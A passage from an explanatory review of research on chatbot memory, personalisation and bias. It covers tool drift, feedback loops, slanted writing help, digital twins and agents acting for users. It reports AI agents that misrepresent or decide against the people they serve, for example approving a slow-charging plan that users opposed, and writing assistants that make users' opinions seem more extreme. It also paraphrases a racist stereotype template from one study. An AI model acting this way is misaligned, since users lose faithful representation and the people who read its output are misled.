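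Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* that newer closed models are also vulnerable to irrelevant memories. They gave eight models memories of a user's private habits and then a professional task that required choosing settings for a software tool. In one example, a user who skims novels asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent picks a "quick" check of the data instead of a comprehensive one.

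Memories of traits such as impatience or thrift led the models to change 38% to 83% of the critical settings for the worse, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories, so not just any stored text would have had the same effect. The difference between the two kinds of memory was 43 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 74 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of that difference came from words that appeared in both the memory and the tool's settings, such as "quick". With memories that shared no such words with the task, the difference fell to 18 points for GPT-5.4 and 63 for Gemini.

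Tests on Llama 3.3 70B help explain the effect, because the memories pushed the model's activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or thrifty would. Memory systems can make this worse by dropping the context when they save a remark. For example, "He skims novels on holiday" may be saved as "prefers speed", which looks like a standing instruction.

Dabas and colleagues refined their scenarios over several rounds to provoke as much change as possible, so the rates describe a worst case. None of the traits was a prejudice. Safety training probably deals with prejudice much more than with impatience, so a model could act on impatience and still resist prejudice. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to studying prejudice by testing whether 18 models deferred to beliefs stored in memory. The median failure rate was 97%, but these cases were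 also chosen because models tended to fail them.

### Tagging prejudiced memories

To limit the growth of bias, Ma and colleagues added a second model, an auditor with no memory of the user. It checks a memory and, if it detects possible prejudice, attaches a tag that names the type of bias, states the stereotype and suggests a correction. For a story about slow older workers, the tag might suggest that the main model consider how experience can make up for lower speed. The paper is inconsistent about when the auditor acts. In the introduction, it tags each exchange before storage, but in the description of the method, it checks memories after retrieval.

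Models that reject open prejudice often miss prejudice in an ordinary story about work. The tag makes the prejudice explicit, so the model can reject it as it was trained to.

The table shows how much average bias rose over 80 turns when 30% of the questions carried a prejudice.

| Main model | Memory design | No remedy | Tags from Llama 3.2 3B | Tags from DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
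| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mem0 | 5.65 | 6.25 | 2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | LangMem | 2.31 | 1.85 | 1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Letta | 1.72 | 1.75 | 0.98 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Mem0 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | LangMem | 2.43 | 2.55 | 1.10 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Letta | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

With DeepSeek as the auditor, tagging cut the rise in bias by 43% to 55%, though bias still grew in every case. The small Llama model was a poor auditor and slightly increased the rise in three of the six cases. Its insensitivity to the user's prejudice may also have kept it from recognising prejudice in the stories.

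A fixed instruction did much less. It told the main model to disregard stereotypes in anything the user said and to rely only on qualifications and facts. With LangMem, it reduced the rise from 2.31 to 2.21 for DeepSeek and from 2.43 to 2.06 for Claude. One likely reason is that the model must still find the prejudiced memories by itself among ordinary exam questions. The instruction also applied to every scenario, whether or not a memory had affected it, and sometimes made the models overcompensate, which widened the gaps again. Its effect weakened as the conversation went on.

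Tagging has drawbacks that these results don't cover. Every check requires another call to a capable model, and an auditor could tag harmless memories. If an older user says she finds new software hard to learn, a chatbot should probably remember this and explain things more slowly. Tagging her remark as a stereotype would make the chatbot less helpful to her.

### What simulated users can't show

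In the study by Ma and colleagues, the simulated user's prejudiced stories came from a prepared list of stereotypes and didn't depend on the model's earlier answers. The user could therefore never become more prejudiced, apologise, lose interest or object to a slanted reply. Bias built up in the memory, but the model's answers didn't affect the user, as they would have to in a feedback loop.

Real users' prejudiced remarks may also be rarer and milder than those in the experiment. In the strongest condition, nearly a third of messages carried a prejudice, and some of the prepared stories were quite blunt. One template blames a failed project on a Black or Hispanic employee's lack of basic skills and hints that the company hired them to fill a quota. A user who makes one ambiguous remark a month might have no measurable effect on the chatbot. But a handful of remarks might be enough to affect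 it, since Dabas and colleagues found that even a small share of slanted memories could produce nearly the full effect in their worst-case scenarios.

The outcome was also a score for an invented stranger. A manager who screens applicants with his chatbot might get similar scores, but most tailored content is advice and drafts, where a bias of the same size could be harder to see.

### People who work with a biased system

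For the feedback loop to work, people must absorb a bias from a machine. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In their main experiment, 50 people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

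The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. A network can exaggerate a small bias because the bias helps it predict noisy answers. If people answered at random but said "more sad" 53% of the time, a network that always gave that answer would be right 53% of the time instead of 50%. When the researchers trained a network on random labels with this imbalance, it called every group "more sad".

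On each trial, a new set of 50 people gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Their first answers show what they had learned from earlier trials, because they had not yet seen the network's response to the same faces. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 49.9% at the start to 61.4% in the last block of trials. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no such change.

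The difference came partly from the network's stronger and more consistent bias, and partly from what participants believed about their partner. When the researchers presented the network as a person, it influenced participants less, and their bias ended at 55.3%. Human answers presented as a machine's raised participants' bias to 54.6%, although the same kind of answers had no effect when correctly labeled as human.

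Another experiment on social stereotypes used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. Participants viewed sets of these pictures for 1.5 seconds each. Before and after the viewing, they chose which of six people, of different races and genders, was most likely to be a financial manager. The share who picked the white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. In a comparison group that viewed abstract patterns, it changed from 28.4% to 27.3%.

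Accurate systems had the opposite effect. In a task about moving dots, people who worked with a program that always gave the right answer became more accurate. Correcting a program's bias could therefore improve people's judgement as well as the answers they get. In the same task, people underestimated how much a biased program had influenced them.

These experiments don't show a personal loop like the manager's, in which a user would get back a stronger version of his own bias. The people who became more biased were not the ones whose answers had trained the network, and they started with almost no bias on the faces task, so they learned a new bias from the machine. None of the systems in these three experiments was a language model, and Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the changes lasted.

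*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) extends the finding to text. GPT-3.5 wrote short descriptions of characters, and participants chose traits for men and women. Their choices became more stereotyped when the descriptions fitted gender stereotypes, and the pattern reversed when the descriptions went against them. The study compared choices made with and without the descriptions, so people may simply have followed the text in front of them.

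### Slanted writing suggestions

A chatbot that helps someone write could influence them more than one that only answers questions, because the user puts the argument into their own words. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others got suggestions from GPT-3 for continuing the text whenever they paused. The researchers had told GPT-3 to argue either for or against social media.

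Writers who received slanted suggestions were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's side as those who did not. The slant also appeared in a survey afterwards, in which 35% of people who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. The average shift was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

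Laziness explains some of the slant in the posts, because people who finished quickly were more affected. But even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote more in line with the program's suggestions. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

People who already held the view that GPT-3 was set to favour accepted more suggestions and were less likely to notice the slant. Of these people, 10% called the suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with that view. A chatbot that repeats a user's own prejudice, such as the manager's, would always match the user's opinion. GPT-3's suggestions also tended to drift towards the writer's view when the writer argued strongly against the assigned one, and the researchers had to repeat their hidden instruction throughout the text to prevent this. An ordinary assistant has no such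 instruction, so it might well continue in whatever direction the user has started.

The model is very old, but later experiments found a similar effect on more serious topics. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a team that included Mor Naaman of Cornell University had more than 2,500 people write about questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw slanted suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the program's position on a five-point scale. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes didn't prevent the shift in their views.

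*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for why a suggestion can influence even a writer who rejects it. Writers with an assistant spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the ones it suggested. For example, a writer who rejects a sentence about the Eighth Amendment is still thinking about that topic.

The researchers chose the slant in all these writing experiments. The results show that text on a screen can shift a person's attitude after one short session. However, the topics were policies, not groups of people, and a view of the death penalty may be easier to shift than a feeling about older colleagues.

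### Five days with a personalised chatbot

If personalisation makes a chatbot more influential, a chatbot that has information about the user should strengthen the user's prejudice more. *Tailored to you*, a randomised trial by Google DeepMind researchers, partly tests this. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

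Most of the main comparisons showed no effect of personalisation. People felt no closer to a personalised chatbot, didn't report confiding more in it, and didn't regret more of what they had shared. They also didn't accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. Feelings of closeness grew over the five days, but at about the same rate in all three groups.

Some exploratory results point the other way. People whose chatbot remembered them accepted more of its plausible suggestions than the group without personalisation. The number of personal details in their messages also rose faster from day to day, which would give a memory system more to store. The researchers didn't correct these comparisons for the number of tests they ran, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

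The trial reported no measure of prejudice or attitudes towards social groups, so its null results aren't evidence that the manager's views would stay the same. It was also designed to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations, and could easily have missed effects as small as those in the 2023 writing experiment. Its results do count against the assumption that a chatbot becomes much more persuasive just because it remembers someone.

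### Whether the loop closes

Evidence from real use is strongest for the first step of the loop, when the model saves notes about the user. Dash and colleagues examined donated memory notes and found that ChatGPT had written nearly all of them without the user asking, although nobody counted how many contained a prejudice. In the Princeton audit, memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own political side. For prejudice against groups, the evidence that memory changes a model's judgements comes from simulated users. Experiments with real people show that biased output can change their judgements, at least for a short time.

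Even if every step occurs, the prejudice may not grow. Whether it does depends on how strong each step is and how quickly the effect fades, as a simple formula shows:

next prejudice = current prejudice × (1 + a × h − f)

Here a is how much the chatbot's answers slant for each point of prejudice in the user, h is how much the user's prejudice rises for each point of slant, and f is the share of the prejudice that fades before the next conversation. If a is 0.5, h is 0.1 and f is 0.02, the prejudice grows by 3% per conversation and is about 80% higher after 20 conversations. If f is 0.08 instead, it shrinks by 3% per conversation and falls by almost half after 20. The experiments give rough evidence about a and h, from different tasks and people, but almost none about f, which could determine whether the prejudice grows or shrinks.

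None of the studies covered here observed the whole loop in real use. To observe it, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use a chatbot with memory on or off for several months, and measure their attitudes towards several groups before, during and after. They would also need to record what the memory stored and how it changed the answers. If attitudes hardened more with memory on, and mainly towards the groups that a user had complained about, that would be good evidence of a loop.

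## What AI adds to text written in a user's name

The marketing manager might also ask his chatbot to write something he will send to other people. Suppose he mildly supports a plan to close a street near his office to cars and wants to write to the council. If the chatbot turns "I'd probably support this" into a firm demand, the councillors will think he feels strongly. The chatbot has then attributed to him a stronger view than he holds, without using a stereotype or a stored memory.

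*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured how large such changes are. Across three experiments, 2,939 people in the UK wrote about political proposals with and without AI. In two of the experiments, a total of 11,091 other people judged the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them.

The main experiment had 1,501 writers and 10,017 readers:

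1. Each writer received three proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each one, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o received the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph, and wrote its own version.
3. The writer edited the AI version until it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would rather use to explain their view.
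4. About ten readers judged each paragraph and its writer on 29 points, from clarity to the writer's likely income.

The main analysis left out the 15.7% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because people would rarely send an AI version they liked less. All 29 judgements changed significantly. The table shows some of the changes on scales from 0 to 100.

| Readers' judgement | Change with AI |
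| --- | --- |
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| Text is clear | +9.5 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer's opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer is open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |

Writers also seemed better educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers, with odds ratios of 5.3, 4.4 and 4.1. If a reader had a 50% chance of placing a writer above a certain level of education, an odds ratio of 5.3 would raise it to 84%. The odds ratio for seeming White was only 1.1, which would raise an 80% chance to about 81%.

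The models weren't told who the writers were, so these changes mostly reflect how the models write for anyone. A counterfactual test would miss them, because Todd's and Claire's letters would change in the same way.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. The comparison was needed because a change in impressions isn't necessarily an error. A writer may be more confident than their own clumsy paragraph suggests, and the AI version could correct that impression.

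AI also made writers seem more alike. Those whose own paragraphs ranked at the 10th percentile for perceived confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th percentile gained only 2.6. Some of this contrast may be due to chance, because a paragraph that got low ratings by chance would probably score higher if rated again. But the overall spread of confidence ratings also shrank, from a standard deviation of 24.1 to 20.5, which this effect can't explain.

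### Effects on trust and persuasion

In a further experiment, 802 readers each had 20p per paragraph to share with its writer. They were told that the writer would receive three times what they gave and could send some back. Readers gave 1.56p more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs. In another experiment, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did.

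Both effects were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions the most. There, the advantage was 2.49p in trust and 2.87 points in persuasion. Where AI had changed impressions the least, the advantage was 0.58p in trust and not significant in persuasion.

Röttger and colleagues suggest that the distortion itself produces these effects. But they chose the high-distortion pairs by their ratings, and distortion tended to be greatest when the writer's own paragraph was weak. AI may therefore have had a larger advantage in those pairs partly because its text was compared with worse writing.

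### Why a full draft still changes

The distortion was largest when the model received only the rating, with an average change of 10.5 points across the 20 judgements scored from 0 to 100. The average change was 10.2 points when the model received bullet points, 6.0 when it was asked to "improve" the writer's full paragraph, and 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" that paragraph.

Giving the model bullet points hardly reduced the distortion, even though a model that has only a number must invent the reasons. The distortion fell substantially only when the model could see the writer's own sentences, which suggests that much of it comes from phrasing rather than from invented arguments.

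Even when a user supplies a full draft, the model replaces much of the user's phrasing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. When asked to make only minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. These edits can easily remove phrases such as "I'm not sure," which show readers how strongly the writer holds a view.

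Some edits changed the argument itself. One student wrote that the advantages of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits and removed "perhaps".

This style probably comes from training on human ratings. Röttger and colleagues suggest that raters prefer answers that sound informed, confident and upbeat, so models learn to write that way for everyone.

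AI doesn't always make opinions look stronger. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. Among those who relied heavily on a chatbot, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote alone. Participants chose how much to use it, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The task also differed from the UK experiment, where the model always received some indication of the writer's position, which it could overstate. A user who just asks for an essay on money and happiness gives the model no position, so it may cover both sides evenly.

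### Why writers accept what they object to

Röttger and colleagues asked the writers to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable they would find each kind of change. Making their writing clearer scored 80.8 on average, but making their political views seem more extreme scored 35.0. Writers also generally disliked the idea of AI changing their apparent emotions or demographics.

Yet they edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and usually slightly. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time.

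Writers may not know that AI has these effects, so the researchers showed a new group of writers a warning before they edited the text and again before they chose a version. Some warnings said AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, some said it makes writing clearer, and some said both. None reliably changed how often people edited or preferred the AI text. Each warning went to only 154 to 185 writers, so the experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but a large effect is unlikely.

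A user can know about the general tendency and still miss it in his own letter. The 4.5-point shift is an average over thousands of paragraphs, and individual readers differ by much more than that. The manager also knows what he meant, so he may read a firm sentence as a fair summary of his mild support, while the councillors have only the sentence to go by.

Alternatively, writers may notice the change but accept it in exchange for clearer text. The changes they found most acceptable were generally also the largest, so the AI version offered them a lot that they wanted. A writer who dislikes seeming more extreme can still reasonably choose a paragraph that is much more informative and only slightly more extreme.

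Of the writers who preferred the AI version, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Some may have found words for a view they already held, while others may have moved towards the view it expressed, as people did in the experiments with slanted writing suggestions.

Lack of effort could explain why people edited the AI's text so little, since they had little at stake. It explains less well why they preferred that text to their own, because they had already written a paragraph and could have chosen it with no extra effort.

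I find a mixture of the second and third explanations most plausible: writers can't easily see the distortion in their own text, and they like the rest of what AI does to it. A good test would show writers how readers had judged both of their paragraphs before asking them to choose. If many then switched to their own version, the main problem would be that they hadn't noticed the distortion. If they still chose the AI version, they would be knowingly accepting the distortion to keep the changes they like.

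### Two attempts to reduce the distortion

Röttger and colleagues next tried to stop models from making opinions seem more extreme. The experiment had 769 writers and used only bullet points as input, the input that had increased extremity the most. Without any remedy, the increase was 7.4 points.

The first remedy was a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, which also described the problem and stated that most writers disliked it. The increase was still 6.2 points, not significantly lower than without the instruction.

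The second remedy had the model write several drafts and a program choose among them. The researchers trained two scoring models on the ratings from the main experiment. One predicted what position readers would see in a draft. The other used the bullet points to predict what position readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. For each draft, the program calculated how much more extreme it would seem:

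δ = |p − 50| − |t − 50|

Here p is the predicted position of the draft and t is that of the writer's own paragraph, both on a scale where 50 is neutral. The program chose the draft with the lowest penalty:

penalty = w × |δ|

The weight w was 0.688 for drafts that seemed too extreme and 0.448 for those that seemed too moderate, because more writers objected to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. Suppose the manager's own paragraph would score 70. A draft that scores 80 has a δ of 10 and a penalty of 6.9, while one that scores 60 has a δ of −10 and a penalty of 4.5. The program would therefore choose the more moderate draft.

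The formula would give a penalty of zero to a draft at 30, even though that draft argues against the street closure about as strongly as the manager supports it. This probably matters little, because drafts based on his bullet points would rarely switch sides.

Choosing among drafts cut the increase in extremity by more than half, to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The gains in confidence and clarity, which writers liked, also each shrank by about 27%. Readers tend to see a confident, clear writer as having a stronger opinion, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others.

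The method for producing several drafts may also have affected their quality, which could explain part of the fall in preference. Comparing the chosen drafts with random ones from the same sets would separate the effect of the method from the effect of the choice. If the trade-off is real, a company that reduces the distortion risks making its product less popular.

All three models in these experiments are now several generations old, but they distorted impressions by almost the same amount, an average of 8.6 to 8.8 points, so the problem didn't come from one company's design. The experiments covered only political writing by people in the UK, and people may check a letter to an employer more carefully.

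### Digital twins

A chatbot that drafts a letter has at least some input from the user about the topic. A digital twin, which stands in for one particular person, may have to answer questions that the person has never considered. If it lacks information about their view, it can answer with what people of the same age, education and party usually think.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested whether giving the twin more data prevents this. Their participants were Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. The researchers gave each person's answers to GPT-4.1 and asked it to respond as that person in 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms and online privacy. The participants took part in the same studies, and the researchers compared them with their twins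 on 164 outcomes.

The main measure was how close the twin's answer came to the person's:

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − twin's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. This measure makes poor guesses look good, because even random answers scored 0.629.

Hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to the twins' accuracy. Twins averaged 0.748 with the full profile and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party, which was not a significant difference. With no information about the person, the model scored 0.734.

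Profile information did help the model rank people. The correlation between twins' and people's answers was 0.080 with no profile, 0.145 with demographics and 0.197 with the full profile. Correlation can rise without accuracy improving. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. Twins that both answer 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person gave the higher answer.

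Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins rely heavily on demographic stereotypes. On average, the full-profile twins' answers differed from those of demographics-only twins by 0.132 of the scale, and from those of the real people by 0.252. In a study of hidden fees, twins of liberal participants exaggerated those participants' support for government regulation. In another study, almost every twin said its father had only finished high school, while the real participants' answers varied much more.

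The distances alone are weaker evidence of stereotyping than they seem. Both kinds of twin came from the same model, so their answers should be similar, whereas people's answers also vary from day to day. A twin may also rely on demographics partly because the rest of the profile contains little that is relevant to the new questions. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same profiles and up to 650 people's answers to each new question, and its predictions still correlated with people's answers at less than 0.29.

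Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Twins built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than those built on GPT-4.1.

### A test with German survey data

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports a more favourable result with data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey. Kinzinger and Hartmann used three open-weight models to build twins of 500 people, each from 38 demographic facts and up to 728 answers. The twins then answered 183 other questions from the survey.

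The table compares GPT-4.1 in the American studies with Qwen 3, one of the three models in the German test. The tests scored some answers differently, so changes within a column are more informative than differences between columns.

| Information about the person | GPT-4.1, accuracy | GPT-4.1, correlation | Qwen 3, accuracy | Qwen 3, correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.65–0.66 | 0 |
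| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 | 0.706 | 0.265 |
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 | 0.762 | 0.504 |

Going from demographics to a full profile raised accuracy by 0.056 in the German test and by 0.002 in the American one. Across all models and set-ups, the highest accuracy was 0.788 and the highest correlation was 0.590.

Personal data also helped most on the questions where a stereotype would be least accurate. On the third of questions that were hardest for the model without a profile, the full profile raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points over demographics alone. On the easiest third, where the most common answer was usually right, it added only 2.2 points. Only one of the three models, Gemma 4, gave answers that were on average clearly less varied than people's.

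This shows that twins don't have to rely on demographics. But the German test was easier because Kinzinger and Hartmann divided one survey's questions at random, so a profile could contain several answers closely related to the one the twin had to predict. For instance, someone's answers about their home help predict another answer about it. More than half of the test questions concerned work, housing or migration, and only about seven of the 183 concerned attitudes, values or personality. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can fill in missing facts about a person than that it can work out their opinions.

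Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) also found favourable evidence on opinions. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, they interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the current version of the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to a standard survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family. With demographics alone, it was right 60.4% of the time, hardly better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). With the interview and other survey answers, it was right 72.8% of the time. People repeated their own answers two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so the extra data closed about two thirds of the gap between its accuracy with demographics alone and people's own consistency.

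The improvement didn't extend to games with real money, where the richer profiles predicted people's behavior no better than demographics did and the simulated players remained too rational. Together, the three studies suggest that a rich profile helps when it covers something close to the question. In an unfamiliar situation, the twin is more likely to answer as a typical person or the model itself would.

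### Agents that speak or decide for someone

An agent that posts or replies for its user needs to detect when the user has no strong view. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models reply to political posts as 1,186 real users of X. When the researchers told DeepSeek only that a user was politically neutral, 71% of its replies were neutral. The share fell to 13% when they instead gave it the user's biography and past posts.

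More personal data made these users seem more partisan. Part of the fall may reflect how the researchers defined neutrality. They averaged the slant of each user's posts, so someone who posted strong views on both sides could count as neutral, and a partisan reply in that person's name might be realistic. The models are also old. But the result is a reason not to assume that an agent will represent someone more faithfully just because it has read more of their posts.

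Users may also never see the reasoning behind decisions made in their name. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents to represent them on home energy. The participants corrected a description of themselves, tested the agent on a few scenarios and refined it when it got their views wrong. In a later survey, they responded to new scenarios themselves and then rated their agents. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

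Fell separately had the agents respond to the same new scenarios, and their answers only partly matched the people's. People sometimes chose neither side, but the agents never did. On a plan to charge electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce, whenever an agent and a person took opposite sides, the agent supported the plan and the person opposed it. The people worried about needing the car in an emergency, while the agents wrote about the benefits for the grid.

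The participants hadn't seen this comparison when they judged their agents. They had mostly seen answers they had already helped to correct, which gave them little idea of how the agent would do on a new topic. Some had also moved towards the agent's views. One man who opposed automated control of appliances decided, after reading his agent's answer, that he objected only to control by outsiders. With 12 participants, the study can't show how common any of this is, but it shows how someone can sincerely approve an agent that would decide against their wishes.

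An AI agent can misrepresent its user while obeying every explicit instruction. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that negotiate on someone's behalf, adapts five duties from the law on human agents. The agent must refuse any terms worse than the user's limit, stay within its authority, keep the user's secrets, make no false claims, and pursue available remedies if the other side stonewalls.

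Suppose the marketing manager lets an agent negotiate his job offer, sets a minimum salary and doesn't mention remote work. Born and colleagues found that models rank stock options higher for men and remote work higher for women. If the agent gives up two days of remote work for stock options because he is a man, it could fulfil all five duties and still trade away what he cared about most. The employer would reasonably believe he had made the choice himself.

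When agents represent many people at once, errors in the same direction add up. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) found it feasible to train models to represent people in groups seeking a consensus. They judge a representative by whether the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with the real person. By that standard, some mistakes may do no harm, because agents' errors can cancel out. But errors like those on car charging wouldn't cancel out. If thousands of households sent such agents to a consultation, the agents could approve the slower charging plan on behalf of people who would have voted against it.

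## Telling useful tailoring from bias, and what can be done

A difference between the answers two users get doesn't by itself show that the chatbot has wronged either of them. Suppose a user mentions celebrating Kwanzaa, an African-American holiday, and then asks for five films. The chatbot suggests more films about Black characters than it otherwise would, as some models did in the film experiment by Yan and colleagues. Some users would welcome this, while others would feel typecast.

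Health advice can be harder to judge. Suppose a user has a sudden, sharp pain in the lower abdomen and asks whether it can wait until Monday. If the user could be pregnant, the cause might be a pregnancy outside the womb, which can be fatal without treatment. The right advice depends on the user's sex. But the user hasn't stated their sex, and the model may have guessed it from a cue such as an interest in sewing.

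### Four tests for a wrongful difference

The strictest test is whether everyone who asks the same question gets the same answer. The film list fails this test even if the user loves the films. In the medical case, a chatbot can pass by covering both possibilities and telling anyone who could be pregnant to get help at once. Jin and colleagues describe a similar answer to their football question that gives the colours of both an American football and a soccer ball. Covering every possibility works well when there are only a few, but a list of five films can't cover every culture.

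The same answer can also suit some people better than others. Kantharuban and colleagues point out that chatbots' default recommendations resembled those for white users, so white users could leave out their race and lose little, while others had to mention theirs to get an equally close match.

A second test allows different answers if they are equally good. The film list passes if this user enjoys it as much as other users enjoy theirs. The medical advice passes if it gets women and men with dangerous conditions to a doctor equally reliably. A reassuring answer that ignored pregnancy would fail, even if everyone got it. Deciding what counts as good is difficult, because a list of five excellent films can still stereotype the user.

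Another test is whether the user would accept the tailoring after learning what caused it and seeing the alternative. Someone who wants a film for a Kwanzaa party might accept film suggestions based on the holiday, while someone who mentioned it in a cooking question last month might not. A woman with abdominal pain would probably accept a warning about pregnancy, but not an answer that blamed her pain on anxiety because she is a woman.

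This test takes account of differences within a group, but users rarely see the answer they would have got otherwise. It also doesn't protect third parties. The marketing manager might learn that his chatbot wrote an advertisement for a "digital native" because he had complained about older colleagues, and still approve of it. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the tension between giving people the biases they want and serving society as a whole.

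Finally, one can ask whether the trait is relevant to the task. Sex is relevant to abdominal pain but not to a salary target. The holiday is relevant to the choice of films if the user wants something to watch at the party, but race alone is a poor guide to a person's taste. Kantharuban and colleagues point out that people of any race may enjoy Japanese films. Almost any trait predicts something on average, so a developer who treats every statistical link as relevant could justify most stereotypes.

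Tailoring to a relevant trait also doesn't help if the model gets the trait wrong. If the model mistakes a man for a woman because he sews, he gets an unnecessary question about pregnancy. Mistaking a woman for a man because she repairs cars is more dangerous, since the model could leave out a warning that might save her life. When a trait is relevant and a mistake would be dangerous, the model should ask about the trait or cover both possibilities.

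For films and other matters of taste, the user's considered view seems the best guide to whether tailoring is useful. For medical or financial advice, it matters more that all users get equally good advice, because a user may be happy with bad advice. Neither test protects an older applicant who reads the manager's advertisement, so tailored text about other people needs a separate check for how it treats them.

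### Three questions from moral philosophy

Jin and colleagues suggest that designers ask three questions about each use of an inferred trait:

1. Does the tailored answer do more good than the untailored one, for whom, and over what period?
2. Does using the trait break any law, such as a rule on privacy or discrimination?
3. Would people agree after wide discussion that the practice is acceptable, and do users know about it and consent?

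The questions come from consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which judges them by duties; and contractualism, which looks for rules people could agree on. Jin and colleagues consider it good for the user when a model adapts to American or British spelling, and bad when it writes worse essays for people from poorer backgrounds. A model that goes along with a user's false beliefs may please the user in the moment but harm society.

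The film list might pass the first question and fail the third, because few users know that a remark about a holiday can change their recommendations. Jin and colleagues don't say which answer should take priority when they conflict, and recommend discussing each case separately. Their second question also treats duty as only obeying the law, so a practice could wrong someone and still pass because no law forbids it.

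In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. This ban doesn't cover gender or age. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian website that published officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, which can reveal sexual orientation (Case C-184/20). The court held that data count as sensitive if someone can infer such a trait by "comparison or deduction", according to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*. This reasoning probably also covers a chatbot that infers a user's religion from a recipe. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR left the definition of sensitive data unchanged, according to Brandstätter (2025) in *Simplifying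 of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*, but it included new rules on using such data to train AI. In October 2026 the member states agreed on a version that would allow this with safeguards, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so the change was not law. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) warns that the proposed exceptions would weaken protection for inferred traits. CIPL, a think tank partly funded by companies, argues in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) that the courts interpret the ban so broadly that it hinders work against bias.

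### Should chatbots say when identity shaped an answer?

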